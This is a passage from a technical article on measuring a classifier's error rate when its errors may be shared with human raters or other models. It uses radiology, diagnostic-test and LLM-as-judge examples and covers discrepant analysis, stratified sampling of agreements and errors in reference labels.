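Suppose half of all knees are injured, and a shadow on the scan matches the true label 85% of the time. Four raters all report the shadow instead of the injury, and each independently misjudges whether the shadow is present on 5% of scans. Estimates from any three raters' answers then put each rater's error rate at 5%. The true rate is 18.5%, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.68. The answers show how well the raters detect some common feature, but the analyst assumes that this feature is the injury. Adding more raters who respond to the shadow would not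 reveal the mistake.

### Choosing a form of dependence

An analyst who expects dependence still has to choose how to model it. Keddie and colleagues simulated five tests on 500 people, half of them infected. Four were blood tests whose errors shared a difficulty term. The fifth was a culture test, which tries to grow the bacterium, and its errors were independent of the others'. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true value when the blood tests were dependent only among infected people.

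| Dependence that the fitted model allowed | Blood tests' sensitivity | Culture's specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 8.3% |
| Among uninfected people only | 79.4% | 8.4% |
| Among infected people only | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Among both | 95.0% | 96.7% |

Ignoring the dependence distorted the estimate for the independent test most, just as it made the person's estimated error rate too high in the three-rater example. Allowing for dependence in the wrong group was no better than ignoring it. Allowing for it among infected people when there was none reduced efficiency by at most 2%, so Keddie and colleagues recommend including it when in doubt. Their most general model was harder to fit, and they discarded 3% to 13% of its simulations because the calculations did not converge reliably.

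In this simulation, the fitted models used the same kind of difficulty term that generated the data. With real data, nobody knows the right form, and it may not be possible to tell from how well a model fits. Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that different dependence models can fit almost equally well but imply different accuracies.

Keddie and colleagues reanalysed data from 320 feverish patients in Thailand, who each had a culture test and four blood tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. All their models assumed that culture never gives a false positive. Some included a shared difficulty term, which applied to infected patients, uninfected patients or both, depending on the model.

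| | Independence | Infected only | Uninfected only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients predicted to test positive on all five (observed: 69) | 49 | 63 | 49 | 65 |
| Patients predicted to test negative on all five (observed: 60) | 55 | 50 | 62 | 58 |
| Culture's sensitivity | 61% | 60% | 74% | 67% |
| Specificity of the IgG blood test | 76% | 74% | 62% | 65% |
| Specificity of the ELISA blood test | 97% | 97% | 88% | 95% |

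The model with dependence in both groups predicted the data best, and the models with dependence in one group followed closely. But these models' estimates of culture's sensitivity ranged from 60% to 74%. A hospital using them to estimate the share of infections that culture misses could get anything from 26% to 40%, depending on which model it chose, and the data give little basis for choosing.

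Schoneberg and colleagues tried to estimate dependence with only three tests. Their model has a covariance for each pair of tests and a term for all three together, in each true class. This gives 15 unknowns, but the data provide only seven free proportions. Their algorithm starts from guesses, holds the dependence terms fixed while it estimates the error rates, then updates the dependence terms and repeats. Each estimate of the error rates involves only seven unknowns, but alternating between the two steps adds no information, so the missing information has to come from the starting values. In simulations, the algorithm did better than a Bayesian method when the initial guesses about accuracy were wrong, and worse when those about dependence were wrong.

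Studies with confirmed diagnoses can provide starting values for the correlations, and Schoneberg and colleagues calculated them from two such studies. For two toxoplasmosis tests in pigs, the correlations were 0.33 among infected animals and 0.49 among uninfected ones. For two tests for the parasitic worm *Strongyloides*, they were 0.18 and 0.17. Because these values differ so much, it would be risky to borrow a correlation from another pair of tests, or from another radiologist and classifier.

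### Several imperfect AI labels

Language models let researchers collect many labels for each case cheaply, so they can use methods that need three or more raters. Egami and Shin assume that the labels are independent given the true label and observed features of the text. Under that assumption, three labels are enough if each is informative and at least one is known to be positive more often on truly positive cases than on truly negative ones.

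The method also works with three groups of labels that are independent of one another, even if the labels within each group are dependent. For example, two GPT models could form one group, two Claude models another and an open-source model the third. Egami and Shin suggest that human labels can form a useful group even when people are less accurate than the models, provided that the people do not see the other labels. Human labels are then useful mainly because their errors differ from those of the models.

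In a simulation that made errors independent by design, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time with three labels, compared with 1.8% for intervals based on a majority vote. A second test used 1,412 online complaints in China to estimate how accusations against prefecture-level officials affected whether local officials reported a complaint to their superiors. The regression coefficient was −1.04 with expert labels and −0.84 with the new method, which used no expert labels. With a single model's labels, it was anywhere from −1.87 to −0.39.

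This is a clear improvement, but in repeated resampling the method's 95% intervals contained the expert figure only 86.2% of the time. Its three labels came from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama-4. Grouping the two GPT models together, as Egami and Shin advise, would have left two groups, which is too few. Three labels are also too few to test whether the two GPT models' errors were independent.

Asking one LLM the same question several times does not replace asking different LLMs. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight LLMs judge ten times whether each answer to a reasoning question matched a reference. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgements was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A latent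 class model that assumed independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of LLM, instructions and question set. An LLM that repeats the same mistake ten times looks reliable for the same reason as two copies of a classifier in the three-rater method.

Zhang and Martinez replace the independence assumption with a form of shared difficulty, in which each answer has its own probability of acceptance. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They assume that the correlation between repeated judgements is the same for right and wrong answers, and that the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If the correlation is unknown, four judgements per answer give four free proportions to estimate four unknowns, but sometimes two different solutions fit. Five judgements are enough in almost all cases. On the balanced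 set, their method's 95% intervals contained the correct false acceptance rate 90% of the time. The method corrects for one model's repeated mistakes, but it does not measure how far a person shares them.

### Correlated language-model judges

Developers often have several language models judge the same output and treat their agreement as evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that these judges share training data, model families and later training, so their errors may not be independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that when a hidden factor affects all the votes on an item, a rule that assumes conditional independence can remain worse than the best possible rule no matter how many judges vote.

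*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) estimates how far the judges' errors correlate with those of reference ratings, which it calls anchors. The estimate depends on the assumption that a single factor accounts for everything the judges' errors have in common. If another source of error affects all the judges equally, the estimator attributes it to the wrong cause. One of the paper's tests can detect this, but it needs a very large sample. When the shared error was fairly strong, the test detected it 6% of the time with 500 items, 16% with 2,000 and 99% with 10,000. The 6% rate is no better than the test's false alarm rate. The paper recommends treating judges from the same family as a block.

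*CARE* (2026) allows for several hidden factors, including the quality of the output and possibly features that sway many judges, such as length. It splits the correlations between judges into a part that a few common factors explain and a part that links only particular judges, then selects groups of judges that are close to independent. This recovers the factors, but identifying which one is quality requires a weak assumption about how good the judges are. The paper says that simple heuristics can replace this assumption in practice, but such a heuristic also has to assume something about what quality looks like. If most judges respond more strongly to length than to quality, it could pick the wrong factor.

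### Predicting the experts instead of the truth

Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, avoid the need for true labels by predicting the experts' most common answer instead. In their main example, a hospital treats the most common answer among its five radiologists as the truth, but asking all five about every X-ray is too expensive. The method predicts that answer from a classifier's probabilities and as few radiologists' votes as possible.

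The method models each radiologist as having hidden probabilities for the possible labels. It models these and the classifier's probabilities, after a transformation, with a joint normal distribution, and learns the correlations as votes arrive. For each new image, it requests votes one at a time from the radiologist whose vote is expected to reduce the uncertainty most, until the estimated chance of predicting the wrong consensus is low enough. On two medical tasks and two sets of everyday photographs, it needed fewer votes on average than the alternatives to predict the consensus perfectly.

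These correlations depend on the classifier's probabilities, the votes collected so far and the prior assumptions, and a hospital can check any prediction by asking the remaining radiologists. But they are correlations between answers, not errors. Two radiologists who are always right make no errors, yet their answers are highly correlated. Kelly and colleagues deliberately treat the human votes as the truth, so the method cannot estimate how often the consensus is wrong. If the same shadow misleads most of the radiologists and the classifier, the method may predict their shared answer perfectly without detecting that it is wrong.

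## Checking dependence against true labels

No model of dependence can detect an error that every rater makes, so a hospital that wants to know how many errors its radiologist and classifier share needs true labels for some of the scans. These labels are expensive. Getting them only for the scans on which the two disagree would save money and reveal which of them is wrong on each, but it would miss every error they share.

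### What checking only disagreements misses

In the example where the radiologist errs on 10% of scans, the classifier on 15% and both on 5%, they disagree on 150 of 1,000 scans. True labels for those 150 show that the classifier was wrong on 100 and the radiologist on 50. If the hospital counts the other 850 scans as correct, it reports an error rate of 10% for the classifier and 5% for the radiologist. Both figures are too low by the joint error rate q, because all 50 shared errors are among the scans nobody checked.

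The check does give the right difference between the two error rates, five percentage points, because a shared error adds equally to both. A hospital that knows the radiologist's error rate is 10% could add this difference and get 15% for the classifier. But any mistake in the radiologist's rate would carry over in full, so a hospital that believed the rate was 8% would get 13%.

### The dispute over discrepant analysis

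Microbiologists argued about the same shortcut in the 1990s. New tests that amplify DNA seemed to detect chlamydia infections that cell culture, the usual reference, had missed. As Green, Black and Johnson describe, researchers responded with discrepant analysis. They ran further tests on specimens that were positive on the new test but negative on culture, reclassified the confirmed ones as infected, and recalculated the new test's accuracy.

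*The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (Hadgu, 1996), published in the *Lancet*, criticised the practice. Miller's 1998 paper on the bias was subtitled "When Two Wrongs Do Not Make a Right". *Discrepant Analysis* (McAdam, 2000) used a hypothetical example to show that the method could greatly inflate a test's estimated accuracy. Others claimed that the method's estimates of specificity were usually less biased than those based on culture. In *Discrepant analysis* (2001), Hadgu rejected that claim and objected to the method on principle, arguing that a new test should not help determine who has the disease.

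The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example that helps judge the dispute. A new test and an older, imperfect one agree on 211 of 220 people, but both are wrong about seven of those 211. The new test is right in eight of the nine disagreements. The table compares the new test's true performance with what two kinds of study would report.

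| | True value | Measured against the older test | After resolving disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86.3% | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| Specificity | 99.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Error rate | 3.6% | 4.1% | 0.5% |

Resolving the disagreements brings the estimate of specificity closer to the truth, as the method's defenders claimed. But it makes the estimate of sensitivity much worse, because six of the seven shared errors are cases of the condition that both tests missed. It also replaces a nearly correct error rate with one that is far too low.

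The FDA advises against revising results in this way, and points out that even settling disagreements by coin flip would increase the apparent agreement. It knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements. Some later studies, such as *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, describe follow-up tests on discordant specimens but do not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

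### Sampling agreements as well

FDA suggests getting true labels for all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. For a person and a classifier, the procedure could be:

1. Record both answers to every case before either party sees the other's.
2. Divide the cases into agreements and disagreements, and count each group.
3. Draw a random sample from each group.
4. Get a true label for every sampled case from someone who doesn't know either answer or which group the case came from.
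5. Calculate the share of errors in each sample, multiply it by that group's share of all cases, and add the results.

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 scans and checks 400 agreements and 200 disagreements.

| | Agreements | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| All scans | 8,500 | 1,500 |
| Scans checked | 400 | 200 |
| Classifier wrong | 24 | 133 |
| Share of checked scans | 6.0% | 66.5% |
| Share of all scans | 5.1% | 10.0% |

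The classifier's estimated error rate is 5.1% + 10.0% = 15.1%. Without the weights, the hospital would divide 157 errors by 600 checked scans and get 26.2%, which is too high because disagreements make up a third of the sample but only 15% of all scans. The radiologist was wrong on the same 24 agreements and on the other 67 disagreements, which gives a weighted error rate of 10.1%.

When q is 5%, checking 400 agreements estimates q with a standard error of about one percentage point. If the hospital knows d and e_H, it can calculate e_M from the identity e_M = d − e_H + 2q, but the standard error of e_M is then twice as large, about two points. Using both samples instead lowers that standard error to 1.1 points and doesn't require knowing e_H. A simple random sample would need about 1,020 true labels to match that precision, compared with 600 here.

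Most of the labels should go to agreements, even though errors are far rarer there. Agreements make up 85% of the scans, so a small mistake in estimating their error rate matters more. In this example, the best division of 600 labels is about 443 agreements and 157 disagreements.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tests the same kind of weighting, but groups a language model's answers by their stated confidence. With 200 true labels, the typical error in the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was 4.56 points when each confidence group received the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when the labels were proportional to group size. A simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping can make the estimate worse if the labels are divided poorly. The method works even if the stated confidence is inaccurate, as long as cases are chosen at random within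 each group.

If the checked cases aren't chosen at random, they reveal very little about the others. Finding 24 errors in 400 agreements would prove only that q is at least 0.24%, and q could be as high as 81% if the classifier and radiologist were both wrong on every unchecked agreement. Hospitals rarely obtain true labels for a random sample of cases, because doctors order further tests when they suspect something. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, conclude that ignoring such selective testing generally biases estimates of accuracy. The size of the bias depends partly on how dependent the tests are, which is what the hospital is trying to find out.

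Small samples can also miss rare shared errors. If none appear among 400 agreements, q could still be about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level, which is large for a classifier that errs on 1% of cases.

### When some agreements cannot be checked

A biopsy may be too risky for patients whom both the radiologist and the classifier consider healthy, which can leave their true labels unknown. Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues faced a similar problem in studies that confirmed only some chlamydia results, and argued that relative measures of accuracy are less prone to bias in such studies.

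In the FDA example, the new test detects 44 of the 51 people with the condition and the older test detects 40, so the new test's sensitivity is 1.1 times as high. A researcher could find this ratio by checking everyone who tested positive on either test, without knowing that 51 people had the condition. But the researcher could not find either test's sensitivity, because the six people whom both tests missed would remain unchecked.

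Follow-up can replace a biopsy for these patients, but it may be less likely to find the disease. Suppose all the shared errors in the main example are missed injuries, and follow-up reveals only 70% of them. The hospital would then estimate q at 3.5% instead of 5%, and the classifier's error rate at 13.5% instead of 15%.

### Repeating the check within groups

An overall estimate of q does not show which cases have the shared errors. The hospital should repeat the calculation separately for injured and healthy knees, and for any subpopulation where it suspects shared errors are concentrated, such as scans from an old machine. The FDA similarly recommends reporting results by clinical site and relevant patient group.

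In the earlier example, the radiologist and the classifier both erred more on scans from the portable machine. They agreed on 56% of those scans, and about 19% of those agreements were wrong. They agreed on 86% of the other scans, and only 0.6% of those agreements were wrong. A hospital that relied on agreement without separating the scans by machine would not know that an agreement was about 30 times as likely to be wrong on a portable-machine scan as on any other scan.

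A random sample may contain too few cases from a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the agreements, a sample of 400 will include only about 20 of its cases. The hospital can check more of them if it weights the group by its true share when combining the results.

Applying the results elsewhere also requires separate figures for each true label. In the FDA example, both tests miss the same 11.8% of people with the condition and wrongly flag the same 0.6% of people without it. When 23.2% of people have the condition, the joint error rate is 3.2%. If this share falls to 7%, the joint error rate falls to 1.4%, although neither test has changed.

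The hospital can also compare the observed disagreement rate with the rate expected from the two error rates if the errors were independent. In the main example, the expected rate is 22% and the observed rate is 15%. Half of this gap, 3.5 points, is the error covariance c. This comparison is useful when a study reports both error rates and the disagreement rate but not the number of shared errors.

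Repeating the comparison within each true label can help explain the gap between predicted and observed disagreement. In the earlier example, where both parties erred more on injured knees, the error rates predict 9.1% disagreement overall, but the observed rate is 7.7%. The predicted and observed rates match within each group, injured and healthy, so the whole gap comes from injured knees being harder to classify.

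### Testing a suspected artefact

Shared errors may be more common on scans with a shadow because the shadow causes them, or because those scans are more often blurred. To test the shadow's effect, the hospital can add it to scans without it, or remove it from scans that have it, and compare the human and classifier answers on both versions.

In the earlier shadow example, the human and the classifier each had a false-alarm rate of 40% with the shadow and 2% without it. If the shadow causes the difference, adding it to 200 shadow-free, healthy scans should increase each one's false alarms from about 4 to about 80. If only the classifier's false alarms increase, the shadow does not explain the shared errors.

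Editing the scan does not change whether the knee is injured, so a person or classifier that gives different answers to the two versions must be wrong on one of them. Even without true labels, the test can show that the shadow affects answers, but true labels are needed to tell whether it causes or prevents errors. The test should also include injured knees, because the shadow can have the opposite effect on accuracy there.

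A radiologist may remember the first version of a scan, so the two versions should go to different radiologists, assigned at random. Editing can also leave traces that affect the classifier's answers. To test for this, the hospital can make a similar edit that doesn't resemble the shadow and check whether the answers change.

A shadow that has a strong effect in the experiment may still explain few of the shared errors in practice if it is rare. If 5% of healthy scans have the shadow, it adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.38 × 0.38, or about 0.007, to the error covariance among healthy scans. If only 0.5% have it, it adds less than 0.001.

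### Errors in the reference labels

So far, the labels used to check the answers have been correct. In practice, they often come from other people, who also make mistakes. The table shows how different reference labels would change the results for the main example, even if the hospital checked every scan.

| Reference labels | Apparent q | Apparent e_M | Apparent c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 5.0% | 15.0% | 0.035 |
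| Wrong on a random 3% of scans | 7.3% | 17.1% | 0.051 |
| Repeat 60% of the shared errors | 2.0% | 12.0% | 0.012 |
| Repeat all the shared errors | 0% | 10.0% | −0.005 |

Random mistakes in the reference labels make errors look more shared than they are, because a wrong label makes two correct answers look like a joint error. Reference labels that repeat the shared errors make errors look less shared than they are. In the bottom row, checking every scan gives the same result as checking only the disagreements, and the radiologist and the classifier appear to complement each other slightly.

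Labels from other radiologists with similar training are poor for finding errors that radiologists tend to share with the classifier. A biopsy, an operation or long-term follow-up is better because it uses evidence that the image does not contain. For some tasks, researchers know the answer because they control how the examples are made, as Tan and colleagues did when they had synthetic pictures generated for their experiment. Where an expert panel has to supply the reference, the FDA recommends setting it up independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any specimens.

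Wrong reference labels are especially common among cases that many models appear to get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Haolin Guo (2026) checked the labels of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, against later human relabellings. According to one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong overall, but 61% were wrong among the images where all 66 classifiers in the main group disagreed with the original label. Most of these unanimous disagreements were therefore not evidence of a shared error.

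The relabellings are imperfect too. Haolin Guo found that two of them agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. This disagreement makes any measurement of a joint error rate of a few percent very uncertain.

Rechecking the reference label only when the person and the model both contradict it can remove false joint errors but never find missing ones, so it has the same flaw as discrepant analysis. The hospital should also recheck a random sample of cases where both answers match the reference.

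If checkers make mistakes at known rates, the hospital can correct for them. Suppose a checker misjudges 3% of right answers and 3% of wrong answers at random. In the main example, the checker would mark 8.5% of the agreements as wrong. The corrected share is (0.085 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.06), or about 5.9%. Multiplying this by the 85% of scans that are agreements gives the correct q of 5%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* extends its calculations to imperfect human verification.

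The correction works only if the checker's error rates hold for cases where the radiologist and the classifier agree. A checker who rarely misses errors overall may often miss the errors they share. Using the checker's average error rate would then bring back the independence assumption, this time between the checker's errors and theirs.

Using a language model as the checker rarely reduces the number of human labels needed. People must first measure how often it accepts right and wrong answers, and a checker that is right most of the time can still accept too many wrong answers to be useful. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compares this approach with having people check the answers directly. Only six of 56 pairings of a model and a checker on a text benchmark needed fewer human labels than direct checking at the same precision, even under idealised assumptions. No pairing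 did on a benchmark with images.

### Why repeated reviews may not confirm a label

Asking more people or models to review a doubtful label until enough of them approve it can still leave a wrong label in place. *JABER* proves that if reviewers share a persistent bias, a method that treats their judgements as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. When reviewers are equally likely to approve a correct label and a wrong one that the bias supports, further reviews do not help distinguish them.

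For example, suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and a shared bias supports half of those wrong labels. Reviewers approve 95% of correct labels, 95% of the wrong labels that the bias supports, and 20% of the other wrong labels. The table shows the chance that a label is wrong after every reviewer so far has approved it.

| Approvals in a row | True chance that the label is wrong | Chance if reviews were independent given whether the label is right |
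|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 0.07% |

The first few reviews catch most of the errors that don't fit the bias. After that, the chance that a label is wrong stays at about 5.3%, however many reviewers approve it. After ten approvals, someone who treated the reviews as independent would put that chance below 0.1%.

*JABER* estimates label correctness and shared bias jointly, and uses the result to decide whether to accept the label, ask for another review, get a new label, send the case to an arbiter or leave it unresolved. A new label comes from someone who answers the question again instead of judging the existing answer. The paper identifies conditions under which this can distinguish a correct label from a biased one. A new label may not help if the bias comes from the case itself, because a misleading shadow, for example, can affect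 a new reading as much as a review.

In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, the method reduced the expected loss from errors and checking by a modest 4.65% on average, compared with tracking correctness and bias separately. The proof that its decisions are optimal assumes that the reviewers' approval rates and the frequency of bias are known. In practice, someone would have to estimate these from cases with trustworthy labels.

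### When no independent reference exists

When no biopsy, follow-up or other independent evidence is available, the FDA recommends reporting the full table of agreements and disagreements, describing the comparison method, and calling the results "agreement" instead of "sensitivity" or "specificity." For estimates that rely on a statistical model, it recommends reporting a range of results under different assumptions.

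A hospital without an independent reference can do something similar for its classifier. It should report the disagreement rate, the human error rate and its source, and then the bounds on the classifier's error. It can then show how the estimate of that error changes with the assumed error covariance, as the next table does for d = 15% and e_H = 10%.

| Assumed c | Corresponding φ | Joint error rate q | Model error rate e_M |
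|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 (lowest possible) | −0.08 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 0 (independence) | 0 | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| 0.010 | 0.12 | 1.9% | 8.8% |
| 0.020 | 0.21 | 3.1% | 11.3% |
| 0.035 | 0.33 | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.050 | 0.43 | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| 0.075 (highest possible) | 0.58 | 10.0% | 25.0% |

Evidence from similar tasks can suggest which rows are plausible. If the correlation here were between 0.26 and 0.34, as Tan and colleagues found for real and synthetic photographs, the classifier's error rate would be between about 13% and 15.5%. But correlations vary so much between tasks that the hospital should still report the whole range and explain why it considers some values more likely. It should also allow for sampling error in d and e_H, which widens the range at both ends.

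The table can also show how much dependence it would take to change a decision. If the hospital requires the classifier's error rate to be below 10%, c must be below 0.015, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.17. The hospital would then need other evidence that the radiologist and the classifier share so few errors.
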